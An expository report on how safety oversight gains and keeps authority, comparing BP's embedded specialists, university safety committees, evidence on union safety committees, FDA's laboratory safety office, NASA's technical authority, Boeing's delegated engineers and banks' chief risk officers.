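It is less clear whether the specialists used their rights. In June 2011, Dudley said that BP was already seeing results. As examples, he said the company had shut down a production platform to repair the pumps that supply water for fighting fires, and a producing field for work on its pipelines. Both decisions were expensive, so someone was taking safety seriously. But PropertyCasualty360 does not report who ordered either shutdown. The managers may have made the decisions themselves, perhaps on a specialist's advice or because the whole company was nervous after the disaster. A better test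 would be how often specialists halted work against the wishes of the unit's manager, and how often those halts were upheld.

The function may have shrunk early on. World Oil (2012) gave its size as 300 experts in October 2012, compared with more than 500 the year before, but the two figures may count different groups of people. The specialists still had authority to intervene and enforce corrections.

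BP judged its own safety in these years favourably. Part of the bonus that executives earned for 2011 was in shares that depended on safety and environmental performance over the following three years. BP wrote in its annual report for 2014 that a board committee had found "strong and consistent improvement and no significant incidents" and had released the shares in full. Although the company was judging itself, a major disaster would have been hard to hide.

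Even if safety did improve, the specialists may not deserve the credit. The Gulf of Mexico spill had nearly ruined BP, so everyone there had reason to be more careful. The company was also under close outside supervision. BP reported in its sustainability review for 2012 that a court had ordered five years' probation, and that the company had agreed to court-enforceable safety measures for drilling in the Gulf, including third-party audits. In Huising and Silbey's account, similar outside pressure kept the coordinators at Eastern working hard. Because of that pressure, BP is a poor test of whether embedded specialists can keep their influence in a company that feels safe.

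Safety staff find it harder to keep their authority years after a disaster, when people have forgotten it and managers want to cut costs. Woods expects safety organisations to be bold after a failure and then to lose influence as production pressure returns. BP reorganised the whole company in 2020, and its *Fourth quarter 2020 results* (2021) put expected departures at about 10,000 people. It is unclear whether the specialists kept their right to stop operations.

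## Safety committees and the power to close a laboratory

If a professor keeps ignoring a safety coordinator's advice, the coordinator can take the problem to a committee. Professors tend to listen to other professors, and with a committee, no one has to close a colleague's laboratory alone. Whether a committee can close a laboratory depends on where its powers come from. Department committees mostly advise. University-wide committees can often suspend work under the university's own rules. A few specialised committees have powers under federal rules, which the university cannot change.

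### Who sits, what they can order and who can overrule them

| Committee | Who sits | What it can order | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department safety committee | Professors, a safety coordinator, sometimes students | Usually nothing; it reviews inspections and makes recommendations | The department head, or a PI who ignores it |
| University safety committee | Senior professors and administrators, with safety staff | Suspension of work, closure of a laboratory, discipline | The president, who gives it its authority |
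| Institutional biosafety committee | At least five people, two of them from outside the institution | Stricter containment; many experiments with engineered genes need its approval | Nobody at the university can waive a required approval |
| Institutional animal care and use committee | At least three people (five if the Public Health Service funds the work), including a vet and an outsider | Suspension of a project that departs from its approved plan | Officials cannot approve a project that it has refused |
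| Institutional review board, for research on people | At least five people, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Suspension or termination of a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm | Officials cannot approve a study that it has refused |

The table shows typical arrangements, but some department committees have more power. At Michigan and Syracuse, for example, the relevant committee helps decide whether halted work restarts.

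Under federal regulations, a dean can block a study that the committee for animal research or for research on people has approved, but cannot approve one that the committee has rejected. This protects the committee from pressure on behalf of a famous scientist, because the dean cannot grant what the scientist wants.

When a committee suspends animal research, a senior official has to review the reasons with the committee, take corrective action, and report to the Department of Agriculture and any federal agency that funds the project. Suspension requires a majority vote at a meeting, so it cannot stop a hazard that will be over in two minutes.

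Biosafety committees operate under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, which can withdraw funding from institutions that do not follow them. The guidelines mainly cover approving experiments and setting containment levels. Universities generally write the power to suspend work into their own policies.

None of these committees would normally review a chemist's use of a liquid that ignites in air. The federal standard for chemical laboratories calls for a chemical hygiene committee only "if appropriate", and gives it no power to close a laboratory. Each university therefore decides what committee, if any, protects its chemistry students, whereas the committee that protects research animals has legal power to halt an experiment.

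### How Eastern decided who could close a laboratory

Eastern University settled with the Environmental Protection Agency through a consent decree, an agreement that ends a case without a trial. The decree required the university to describe the consequences for people who did not follow its safety procedures. Eastern's first description was two pages long. Its final one, five years into the process, was twelve pages long and sorted incidents into three levels, which Huising and Silbey quote at length.

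| Level | What counts | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An isolated, unintentional lapse that causes no harm and poses no immediate risk | A conversation or oral warning, retraining, help from the department's committee or coordinator |
| Moderately serious | An unintentional failure that is repeated or systemic to a limited extent, or one incident that poses a moderate immediate risk | An oral or written warning, a review by peers, a corrective plan, suspension of the activity until the plan is ready or complete |
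| Very serious | A persistent or extensive failure, or one incident that is intentional, does significant harm or poses a significant immediate risk | Peer review and a plan, an appearance before a university committee, limits on buying hazardous materials, suspension of research funds, closure of the laboratory, dismissal |

The department's safety committee decided each incident's severity level, which gave it a lot of influence over closures, even though a university-wide committee had ultimate responsibility for discipline. A laboratory could face closure only if the PI's own colleagues were willing to call the incident very serious.

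The rules listed factors for the department committee to consider, including harm to people and the environment, damage to the university's reputation, and whether the act was deliberate, but did not specify how to weigh them. The first principle was that there was "no 'mandatory sentence' for any incident". Eastern expected each department to build its own "common law" from past decisions, with safety staff checking that departments treated similar incidents alike. But since minor incidents usually left no written record, most decisions could not serve as precedents. The university's lawyer worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule".

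There were good reasons to avoid fixed penalties. The system's designers spent part of one meeting on the difference between a coffee cup in a bin by the door and a half-drunk one on the counter. Someone suggested treating housekeeping as a minor issue. A facilities coordinator objected that clutter can be hazardous, because a motor in his laboratory had melted and dripped hot plastic inches from packing material. A professor replied that some students simply live more cluttered lives, and warned against becoming "hygiene police". Both had a point, and no written definition of clutter would have satisfied both of them.

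It is also hard to know how serious a lapse is until something goes wrong. Eastern's designers saw a forgotten lab coat as a mistake that a colleague would correct on the spot. At UCLA, safety staff reported 31 findings to a professor in November 2008. These included missing lab coats, along with many findings about signs, waste labels and first-aid equipment. The fatal accident in the professor's laboratory happened less than two months later, and the technician was not wearing a lab coat.

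Fixed penalties would also have punished some PIs for the facilities office's slow repairs. The final rules took into account how much control the person responsible, rather than the institution, had over the cause.

### The fear of automatic escalation

Eastern built its management system so that the university could notice repeated problems and respond to them. Scientists were afraid that, if the system worked as intended, a series of trivial lapses would add up to a serious incident without anyone having judged any of them serious.

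Their fear was reasonable, because inspectors in the study of 236 laboratories found a little over four violations per laboratory per year. If Eastern had counted every third finding as a moderately serious incident, the average laboratory would have risked suspension every year. Yet the Environmental Protection Agency had considered all but one of Eastern's 3,000 violations minor.

The scientists won most of this argument. The rules left room for judgment at every level, and the weekly checks by student representatives stayed out of the database. Professors on the design committee also wanted the university-wide committee to concentrate on extreme cases and leave the rest to departments. This discretion protected researchers from pointless penalties, but a committee member who didn't want to confront a colleague could always find a reason not to.

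The same people were much keener on records when they felt wronged. After the design committee finished its work, the lawyer edited the document. Many of her changes were only grammatical, but they offended the members so much that they stopped participating for a long while. The members asked for complete minutes and officially recorded votes before they would continue.

Eastern seldom needed its highest committee. The head of radiation protection could remember only three incidents reaching that level in more than 25 years. In one of them, a scientist had intentionally broken the rules and said so in an email, and the university's president recommended dismissal.

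Before the audit that certified Eastern's compliance with the consent decree, the safety office ran a practice audit and deliberately chose "bad actors" to interview. It wanted to see how badly they would do and to make the real auditors less likely to pick them. Eastern passed the real audit even though many faculty members knew little about the system. An auditor can confirm that a university has a committee with the power to close laboratories, but that is only weak evidence that the committee would use it.

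### A PI who ignored his inspectors for years

A coordinator interviewed for the study of 236 laboratories gave the clearest account of a committee changing a PI's behaviour. Her most difficult laboratory had the same inspection findings for several years. She would go through what needed fixing with the laboratory's safety representative, then return a few weeks later to find that nobody had done anything.

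Eventually the department's safety committee stepped in. The PI admitted that he had received the findings repeatedly but had not thought they were important. Under pressure from the committee, he started asking questions, and safety staff explained the regulation or university policy behind each request. The coordinator thought this pushed him closer to caring. But the laboratory improved only partly, and she still had to prod it to stay up to standard.

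In her account, the committee's attention was enough to make the PI talk to safety staff, who then did most of the persuading, so the committee did not have to close anything. This process took years, though, and the coordinator had been right from the beginning. The committee could have helped more by setting a deadline after the second or third identical finding.

Another interviewee said that the university sent a warning letter after a laboratory had failed two or three inspections in a row. In the letter, the university said that it would order the laboratory closed if problems remained at the next inspection, and that it would have to notify any federal agency funding the research. Every PI who received such a letter had responded. The researchers searched the university's records and found that it had closed laboratories for financial misconduct or scientific fraud, but never for safety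 violations.

The threat of closure can work without anyone carrying it out because complying usually costs much less than a closure. Suppose a month's closure would cost a research group $100,000 in wasted salaries and delays, and fixing the problems would cost $5,000. The PI should fix them if he thinks there is more than a 1-in-20 chance that the university would otherwise close the laboratory. He might estimate a lower chance if he knew that the university had never closed one. The threat also comes late, because students have to work with the hazard while the laboratory fails one inspection after another.

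### The claim that union committees halve injuries

Neither of these accounts shows that a committee prevented an injury. There is better quantitative evidence from industry, where safety committees are usually joint committees of managers and workers or their union representatives. These committees mainly help workers get managers to act, so the evidence applies only loosely to committees of professors.

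The best-known figure comes from Reilly and colleagues (1995), who analysed 432 private manufacturing workplaces from a 1990 national British survey. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting workers, and 4.9, or 54% lower, where there was a safety committee whose worker members were all appointed by unions. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) set out these results in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* and then tried to reproduce them.

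British safety authorities and unions repeated this result for years, sometimes carelessly. In 2003 the Health and Safety Commission wrote that organisations with union safety committees had injury rates 50% below average. But Reilly and colleagues had compared them with workplaces where managers acted alone, not with the average. The average rate across manufacturing was 5.3, and the rate with union safety committees was 4.9, only about 8% lower.

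The original results were also less favourable to unions than the headline finding. Committees with no union appointees had an estimated rate of 5.7, nearly as low as the rate for all-union committees. Committees with some union appointees did worse than either, at 7.2.

When Nichols and colleagues repeated the analysis, most of the effect disappeared. Their estimate for management acting alone was 5.1 instead of 10.6. The estimate for all-union committees was 4.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. They attribute this to the model, which had more than 40 variables for 436 workplaces. Some categories contained only a few workplaces, so small differences in how the researchers sorted them could change the results a lot.

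A simpler model, with fewer industries and all forms of consultation combined, gave 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees with consultation and 3.4 without. This reduction of about 15% was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064). The same comparison in a 1998 survey gave a reduction of only about 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

In *The Union Effect*, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, still cites the halving of injuries. It correctly adds that the 2004 re-analysis by Nichols and colleagues supported the general conclusion that safety should not be left to management. But the re-analysis also found that the more specific and more famous claim, the halving of injuries, was unreliable.

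### How selection and reporting distort the numbers

Comparing workplaces with and without safety committees can understate the benefit of committees, because dangerous workplaces have more reason to set one up. For example, a foundry might have 12 injuries per 1,000 workers and a biscuit factory six. If the foundry starts a committee that cuts its rate to nine, its injury rate will still be 50% higher than the factory's, even though the committee prevented a quarter of the foundry's injuries.

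Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found this pattern in the 1998 survey, where unions gravitated to accident-prone workplaces and appeared to reduce injuries there. Nichols and colleagues criticise his statistics, which used only a fraction of the available workplaces. But their own tests also indicated that they could not treat the presence of a committee as independent of the injury rate. In 1990, British law gave only unionised workplaces the right to demand a committee, so anything that attracts unions could distort the comparison.

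Correcting for this made consultation look better. Nichols and colleagues estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with it and 36 without, a reduction of 28%. Their correction used pay as an extra source of information, but pay may itself reflect how dangerous the work is, so this estimate is not very secure either.

Selection can also make committees look more effective than they are. A company whose managers care about safety may set up a committee, buy better machinery and train its staff, and the committee will then get credit for the effects of all three.

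A good committee also encourages people to report injuries, which makes its effect on safety harder to measure. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and workers report half of them. A committee reduces the number to 80 but persuades workers to report three-quarters. The official count rises from 50 to 60, so the committee appears to have made the factory more dangerous. This might explain why another analysis of the 1998 survey that Nichols and colleagues describe, by Fenn and Ashby, found more reported injuries and illnesses where such arrangements existed. Counting only injuries that are hard to hide, such as amputations, would help, but these are rare, so a study would need a very large number of workplaces.

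### Pennsylvania's discount for having a committee

A study that follows the same firms over time avoids some of these problems. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered employers with a certified joint committee a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance. The committee must have operated for six full months and meet other requirements, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *Certified Safety Committee Information*.

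Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, matched participating firms with similar firms outside the programme and compared their injury rates. Larger firms and those with more injuries were more likely to join. The higher injury rates could have made the programme look more effective than it was, since a firm that joins after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer injuries the next year. Even so, injury rates fell no faster among participants than among other firms.

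Injury rates fell more at firms that complied well with the programme's rules than at those that complied poorly, and they fell at firms that trained their committee members as required. Liu and colleagues could detect no overall effect because so many firms broke this and other requirements. The committees may not have caused the better results, since firms that train their committees probably also take other safety measures, such as repairing their machines.

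The discount may have encouraged committees that existed mainly on paper. Connecticut requires committees at all employers with 25 or more employees. *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees* (Morse, Bracker and colleagues, 2013) estimated that an average manufacturing committee there used 1,167 hours of staff time a year, worth about $40,500. A 5% discount would cover that cost only if a firm paid at least $810,000 a year in premiums. A smaller firm could save money by getting its certificate and holding short meetings. Committees that prevent injuries save money in other ways, but those savings are less certain than a discount.

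Compulsory committees may reduce injuries more than Pennsylvania's voluntary ones. Morse and colleagues cite a comparison of American states in which laws requiring committees affected injury rates more than any other state-level factor studied. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Which features matter

Researchers agree more about what makes a committee effective than about how much committees achieve on average. A systematic review of 31 studies, which also drew on experts from across Canada, found that successful committees had a clear and broad mandate, backed by legislation or a union. It also stressed training and information, a suitable mix of members, and commitment from senior managers. The review found little evidence-based detail on how to put these into practice. A likely reason, given in *The everyday functioning of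 joint health and safety committees in unionized workplaces*, is that researchers have concentrated on outcomes such as injury claims and know little about what happens inside committees from day to day.

Giving committees the authority to decide has the most support. Morse and colleagues surveyed 380 committee members at 176 manufacturing workplaces in Connecticut and compared their answers with injury records. Workplaces that corrected problems faster had lower injury rates. A committee that can order a repair will usually get it sooner than one that has to recommend it to a manager, who must then find the money. The survey cannot show that speed caused the lower rates, since a factory with few injuries may also have fewer problems to fix.

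Formal authority also needs support from outside the committee. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005), in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, a report for Britain's safety regulator, studied ten cases in the chemical and construction industries. They concluded that worker representation depends on strong laws, effective outside inspection and senior managers committed to it, and most of their cases lacked these conditions. In the chemical industry, the workplaces with the most developed consultation had better accident records than the industry average. But these workplaces also managed safety more systematically in general, which may explain part of the difference.

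The evidence on **training** is mixed. Training was associated with fewer injuries in Pennsylvania, but in Connecticut, Morse and colleagues found no link between injury rates and how highly committee members rated their training. Pennsylvania's auditors checked whether firms had provided the required training, while the Connecticut study relied on members' own ratings. Most Connecticut committees said that members learned from one another, and members who have only seen their own committee may not know what their training lacks. It would be sensible for a university to train professors before asking them to judge how serious a colleague's incident was, especially if the hazard is outside their own field.

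Having managers on a safety committee matters because somebody has to approve the spending, but adding more of them does not seem to help. In Connecticut, the number of managers on a committee was not significantly related to injuries. Workplaces with more hourly workers on the committee had slightly lower injury rates, but the correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Injury rates were higher where managers thought the workplace was much safer than the hourly workers on the committee did. Perhaps these managers were not hearing about hazards, or perhaps frequent injuries had made the workers pessimistic. Either way, a department head who sits on the committee should ask the students and technicians what they think before giving an opinion.

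No industrial study tests the value of **peers of equal rank**, because factory committees rarely have to discipline a prominent scientist. The evidence comes from universities and is mostly anecdotal. In *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, The Art & State of Safety Journal Club's discussion of the Eastern study, one participant thought that universities had little influence over faculty behaviour unless they hired for the behaviour they wanted, rewarded it or had faculty peers demand it. Another said that at Texas Tech, before a laboratory accident there, "individual oversight often meant no oversight".

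Peers can also be too lenient. A professor who judges a colleague's laboratory may later need that colleague's vote for a promotion, or find the colleague on the committee that inspects her own laboratory. Universities could reduce this problem by borrowing from the federal rules for research on people, which require review boards to include at least one member from outside the institution and bar anyone with a conflict of interest from reviewing a project. A chemist from another department would understand the hazards well enough and have less to lose by voting to close the laboratory.

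## Reporting lines, budgets and access to senior leaders

A committee member from another department can vote against a PI because she needs nothing from him. Full-time safety staff need that freedom even more, since they deal with the same PIs all year. Whether they have it depends a lot on their reporting line, the chain of managers who direct, assess and pay them.

### What a reporting line controls

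A safety officer's manager decides which laboratories she visits, writes her appraisal and recommends her pay. If she finds that a famous laboratory keeps solvents next to a heater, her manager can pass the warning up, soften it, or tell her to talk to the PI again. Each extra layer of managers makes the warning less likely to reach senior leaders. If every manager passes on an awkward warning four times out of five, it reaches the top 64% of the time when it goes through two managers and 41% of the time when it goes through four.

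On organisation charts, a solid line usually means full reporting and a dotted line means an advisory link. A safety coordinator in a chemistry department might have a solid line to the department head and a dotted one to the university's head of safety, who can send her policies and ask for reports but can't give her orders. When the two disagree, she will probably side with the one who sets her pay, as the safety managers at Monteiro's oil company tended to.

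A safety office's budget, right to enter laboratories and access to senior leaders are all separate from its reporting line. An officer who formally reports to the university's president may have no money for inspectors and may never get a meeting with the president. An officer several layers down can have a standing right to call the president. Even a well-funded office may need a laboratory's permission to enter.

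### Smallpox in a cold room

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a safety office that was weak in its reporting lines, budget and access to senior leaders. The best account is a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, *Laboratory Safety* (2020).

In July 2014, staff found boxes of decades-old smallpox vials, some containing live virus, in the cold room of an FDA laboratory outside Washington. When GAO audited FDA, the agency had about 2,400 laboratories at 56 sites, belonging to seven of its eight "centres", the divisions that regulate food, vaccines and other products. (GAO counts the office that runs the field laboratories as a centre.) Each centre had its own safety staff and wrote most of its own safety rules.

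A working group from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed these arrangements in 2015 and recommended that safety staff report to headquarters instead of to the centres they oversaw, that funding come from a central source, and that the head of laboratory safety have direct access to FDA's Commissioner. FDA hired a director that October and formally established what became the Office of Laboratory Safety in February 2017. But it added the office to the existing programmes instead of replacing them. The centres kept their safety staff and paid for much of the new office.

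Brennan (2016), in *Congressmen Question FDA Over Office of Laboratory Safety*, reported that two members of Congress wrote to the FDA Commissioner, Robert Califf, before the office opened to ask why the agency had no budget request or staffing level for it.

Califf was the office's main supporter. He signed its strategic plan on 19 January 2017 and resigned the same month, before the office formally existed. FDA leaders told GAO that later Commissioners did not reaffirm the office's importance or propose a different role for it. One member of a centre's safety staff did not realise that the office had any authority outside the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

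The three centre directors whom GAO interviewed thought the office's role should not include certain areas, such as science, laboratory quality and inspections. They had some grounds for objecting to more inspections, because their own staff already inspected the laboratories and, in some cases, the CDC did too. GAO replied that a second inspection can be worthwhile if a mistake could release a deadly pathogen.

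In March 2019, FDA moved the office down a level, so that its director reported to the Chief Scientist instead of the Commissioner. The same reorganisation moved most of the centre directors up to report directly to the Commissioner. The safety director now ranked below the people he was overseeing, although GAO had argued since 2008 that they should have equal rank.

The Chief Scientist and two of the three centre directors told GAO that the move had not affected the office's authority, but the office's staff said that centres had become less responsive to their requests. Both sides had a stake in the answer, but the change in the office's director's access to the Commissioner favours the staff's account. The two had met every month before the move, and they met less often afterwards because the meetings now included other leaders and were harder to schedule. The working group had accepted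 that the office might sit under the Chief Scientist, but only if its director could still take safety problems to the Commissioner quickly.

The reorganisation also took the occupational health staff, who deal with employees' injuries and illnesses, away from the office. The director said 80% of their cases involved laboratory work. The office's staff said that in the second half of 2019 the health unit failed three times to tell a centre's safety staff about an incident an employee had reported, which delayed the investigations.

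### Safety staff who answered to the centres

The office wrote the safety policies, but the people who carried them out worked for the centres. The office could only ask the centres to comply. If a centre refused, FDA's policies did not require the centre's director even to respond to the office's concerns.

One centre told its safety staff to leave PIs' names off the inspection results they sent to the office, although the office had asked for them. The centre's managers argued that inspections are about laboratories and findings, and that omitting names encourages teamwork. They discussed the matter with the office but still left the names out. This is a reasonable way to stay on good terms with researchers, but it makes it hard for anyone outside the centre to notice when the same PI has had the same problem for years, as happened in the worst cases in the study of 236 university laboratories.

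At another centre, safety staff kept using their own inspection checklist instead of the office's standard one, which included items to cover federal, state and local requirements. One of them said that the standard checklist wasn't user-friendly and that they would switch only if the centre's management told them to.

Incident reports were slow as well. The office required centres to report an incident within seven days and investigate it within another 14. In 2019 the averages were 16 days and 47 days. Some of the delay came from incidents staff had entered in a different database, so a stronger reporting line would not have fixed all of it.

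### Money from the people it inspected

Between 2017 and 2020, the centres supplied 44% to 59% of the office's annual funding, and the office had to negotiate with them for it each year. One centre director said that funding should depend on the value the office added. This is a sensible way to pay for computer support but a bad way to pay for an inspector, because a centre that has just received a critical inspection report may not think the inspector added much value.

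The money also came late. In 2018 and 2019 the centres paid in the third and fourth quarters of the financial year, and in 2020 the office did not get the money until the end of May. Because the amount could change from year to year, the office could not use it to hire permanent staff. FDA had once sent Congress a list of 35 positions for the office, of which six were filled by October 2019. The office's director wanted six inspectors but had no permanent ones, so the office used contractors. It got the money so late that it had to take them from an existing contract, and some could not do inspections on their own.

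These were small sums for FDA. The office's target budget for 2020 was about $7 million, or roughly 0.2% of the agency's $3.3 billion appropriation from Congress. FDA said it had not asked for more because of competing priorities.

FDA then planned to pay for most of the office through its working capital fund, a pool that the centres pay into for shared services. This would give the office its money on time and let it hire permanent staff. But the plan needed approval from the fund's governing council, where centre directors held eight of about 11 seats, and from a working group of the centres' executive officers. The working group voted twice to leave the office out before agreeing in March 2020 to include it.

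FDA's leaders saw no conflict of interest in this, and the safety offices at the CDC and the National Institutes of Health also relied on contributions from the units they served. GAO gives no example of a centre cutting the office's money to punish it. But an office that needs the centres' votes every year has a reason to avoid annoying them, and it could become timid even if no centre threatens it.

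### Inspectors who had to call ahead

FDA's policy let the office carry out routine and ad hoc inspections, but did not specify whether it had to announce them. The office thought it could arrive unannounced, but FDA told GAO, in a written answer that the Chief Scientist had reviewed, that the office could not. A laboratory that knows the date can prepare, so an inspector who gives notice learns less about its ordinary work.

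One centre turned down some of the office's requests to visit its laboratories and learn how they worked, although the centre's own safety staff thought the office should come. An official from the office said the centre had explained that it had not budgeted for its own leaders to attend. The centre told GAO that leaders attended such visits as a courtesy.

The office had no permanent inspectors to send, so a right of entry alone would not have helped much. Money alone would not have helped much either if a centre could refuse a visit or ignore the findings.

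GAO did not establish that any of this caused accidents. It read three full incident reports out of 223, and it compared the office with GAO's own list of what good oversight requires, not with a better-designed office elsewhere. The office had done useful work despite its position. It replaced the centres' separate rules with common ones, started collecting reports of near misses, and wrote training courses. The share of centre safety staff who had completed legally required training rose from 56% to 66%.

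### What FDA has fixed since 2020

GAO made five recommendations, and FDA's parent department agreed with all of them. Government Executive (2020) reported that then-Commissioner Stephen Hahn had set up a working group that might reorganise the reporting structure. According to GAO's status list, last updated in December 2025, FDA has fully carried out one of the five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Status | What FDA had done |
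|---|---|---|
| Settle what the office does and what the centres do | Partially addressed | Finished an outside review in 2021; merged the office with occupational health in fiscal year 2024; had yet to write a new strategic plan |
| Deal with duplication, overlap and fragmentation | Partially addressed | Worked on its safety documents; senior leaders were still considering what to centralise |
| Plan how leaders will keep telling staff that laboratory safety matters | Partially addressed | Sent messages to staff, most recently in March 2022; had no lasting plan |
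| Give the office authority and access to laboratories | Implemented | Changed its rules in 2024 to provide for unannounced inspections |
| Assess and reduce the risks of funding the office through the centres' pool | Open | Said that it would keep seeking money directly from Congress |

The access that FDA granted is weaker than the "implemented" status suggests. GAO closed the fourth recommendation partly because the office's duties now include "sufficient unannounced inspections". FDA's staff manual (FDA, 2024) does not use those words. It refers instead to a federal regulation on inspecting government workplaces, which requires inspections every year but says only that agencies "should" make enough of them unannounced. A centre director who wanted to keep inspectors out would have a harder argument to make than in 2020, but might still succeed.

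FDA told GAO in August 2025 that the office had done 41 laboratory inspections since 2022. The plan in 2020 was to inspect around 800 ordinary laboratories a year, a third of the total. One inspection may cover many laboratories, so the gap could be smaller than it looks, but 41 inspections in about three years is not many for an agency with 56 laboratory sites. GAO does not report how many of the 41 were unannounced.

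The office's funding has improved more than the recommendation's status suggests. In 2024 FDA reported that the office had $5.6 million from Congress and $1.79 million from the centres' pool. If it had no other funding, the centres' share had fallen to about 24%.

The merged office, now called the Office of Occupational Safety and Health, still reports to the Chief Scientist, and its functions still include working "in collaboration with FDA Centers and Offices", according to FDA's *Office of Occupational Safety and Health*. The merger reversed part of the 2019 split by combining laboratory safety with the occupational health unit.

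In an organisation chart for October 2024, FDA (2024) lists the safety office under the Chief Scientist, alongside several offices that run laboratories. The Chief Scientist can order those laboratories to obey the safety office, whereas no centre director had to obey it in 2020. But now, when the safety office criticises one of those laboratories, it is criticising its own boss's operation. Some responsibilities still overlap, since a different office under the Chief Scientist monitors compliance with workplace safety rules at the regulatory testing laboratories (FDA, 2024).

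In October 2024, three Republican members of Congress requested information about FDA's oversight of laboratory safety (Field 2024, *GOP Pols Want Probe Into FDA Laboratory Safety*). The department's inspector general then announced a review of whether the office has enough authority and independence (HHS OIG 2025, *FDA Oversight of Laboratory Safety*). The inspector general expected to publish the report in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

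FDA has reorganised again. From 1 October 2026, its Office of Operations was due to take over finance, personnel and computing from the centres, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA to Centralize Administrative Functions, Generalize Inspectors* (2026). Public accounts of the plan do not mention laboratory safety, so it is unclear whether the centres will keep their own safety staff.

### NASA's second chain of command

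NASA went further in separating safety staff from the programmes they oversee. The board that investigated the 2003 Columbia accident found that the shuttle programme had been paying for much of its own safety oversight. Safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam that had hit Columbia's wing, but were passive.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have full line authority over the shuttle's safety staff, much as the CDC's working group later recommended for FDA.

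In the version NASA eventually adopted, a programme manager still runs the project, but separately funded engineers, safety officers and medical officers hold "technical authority" over its requirements. The manager needs the relevant authority's agreement to depart from a requirement. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, ultimately to NASA's Administrator.

NASA tested the principle in June 2006, when the system was still new. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank again. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections and decided to launch. They did not contest the decision further, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned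 safely.

The safety reporting line worked here, because the objection reached the top intact and both men kept their positions. But the person at the top was also responsible for getting the shuttle flying again. A reporting line can ensure that the right person hears a warning, but not that they act on it.

NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three. Any improvement could also have come from NASA's changes to the fuel tank and its new inspections of the shuttle's heat shield in orbit.

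### Boeing engineers who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's engineers to certify parts of the design on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft well and have full access, but Boeing pays them and loses money if they delay an aircraft.

Boeing surveyed these engineers in 2016, and a House of Representatives committee later published the results. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress ordered a review by an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people before it reported in February 2024.

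By then Boeing had changed how it managed the engineers. The panel concluded that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salary and about whom to furlough first. Changing the organisation chart tends not to address this, because an engineer with a different boss and a legal duty to the regulator can still worry about who ranks him when the company cuts jobs.

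The panel assessed the system and did not count how often Boeing retaliated against anyone. Its finding is about the incentives engineers face, and we can't use it to work out how many aircraft parts they approved against their better judgment.

### Banks whose risk officers had more standing

Banks provide better data, because they publish their executives' pay and investors reprice their shares every day. A large bank usually has a chief risk officer, who is supposed to stop its traders and lenders from taking too much risk. Those traders and lenders bring in the money, as principal investigators do at a university.

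In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored about 70 of the largest American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management from the mid-1990s to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was one of its five best-paid people, and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience. The main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days each year.

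Banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk and higher return on assets in the next. Those with higher scores before the 2007–2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied the chief risk officer's reporting line. The sample was 372 American banks, with details about the risk officer for a smaller group of them. During the crisis, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

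These are the most relevant numbers available on reporting lines, but they do not prove that a better reporting line makes a bank safer, because no one assigned reporting lines to banks at random. A cautious board may give its risk officer more standing and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, and its bank would have done well in 2008 whoever the officer reported to. Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, but the problem remains if a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the risky assets at the same time.

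Banks that plan to take big risks might also hire more powerful risk officers, which would bias the results in the opposite direction, as with safety committees in dangerous factories.

The first study's score also combines rank, pay and committee meetings, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The second study covers a single crisis. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complicated derivatives. One of their explanations is that other managers became less careful because risk was now someone else's job. PIs might react the same way if their university gives its head of safety a senior title.

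### What distant staff miss

FDA's centres had one good argument against moving their safety staff to headquarters, which was that the move could create an "us versus them" mentality and cut the staff off from the researchers who need their advice. A member of the safety staff made this argument to GAO, which accepted that this could happen. Woods describes the same conflict between independence and involvement, and the coordinators at Eastern faced it too.

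The loss of knowledge could be large. If FDA's office had got the six inspectors it wanted, it would have visited an ordinary laboratory once every three years. A health physicist at Eastern who came by two or three times a month would have made 72 to 108 visits in that time.

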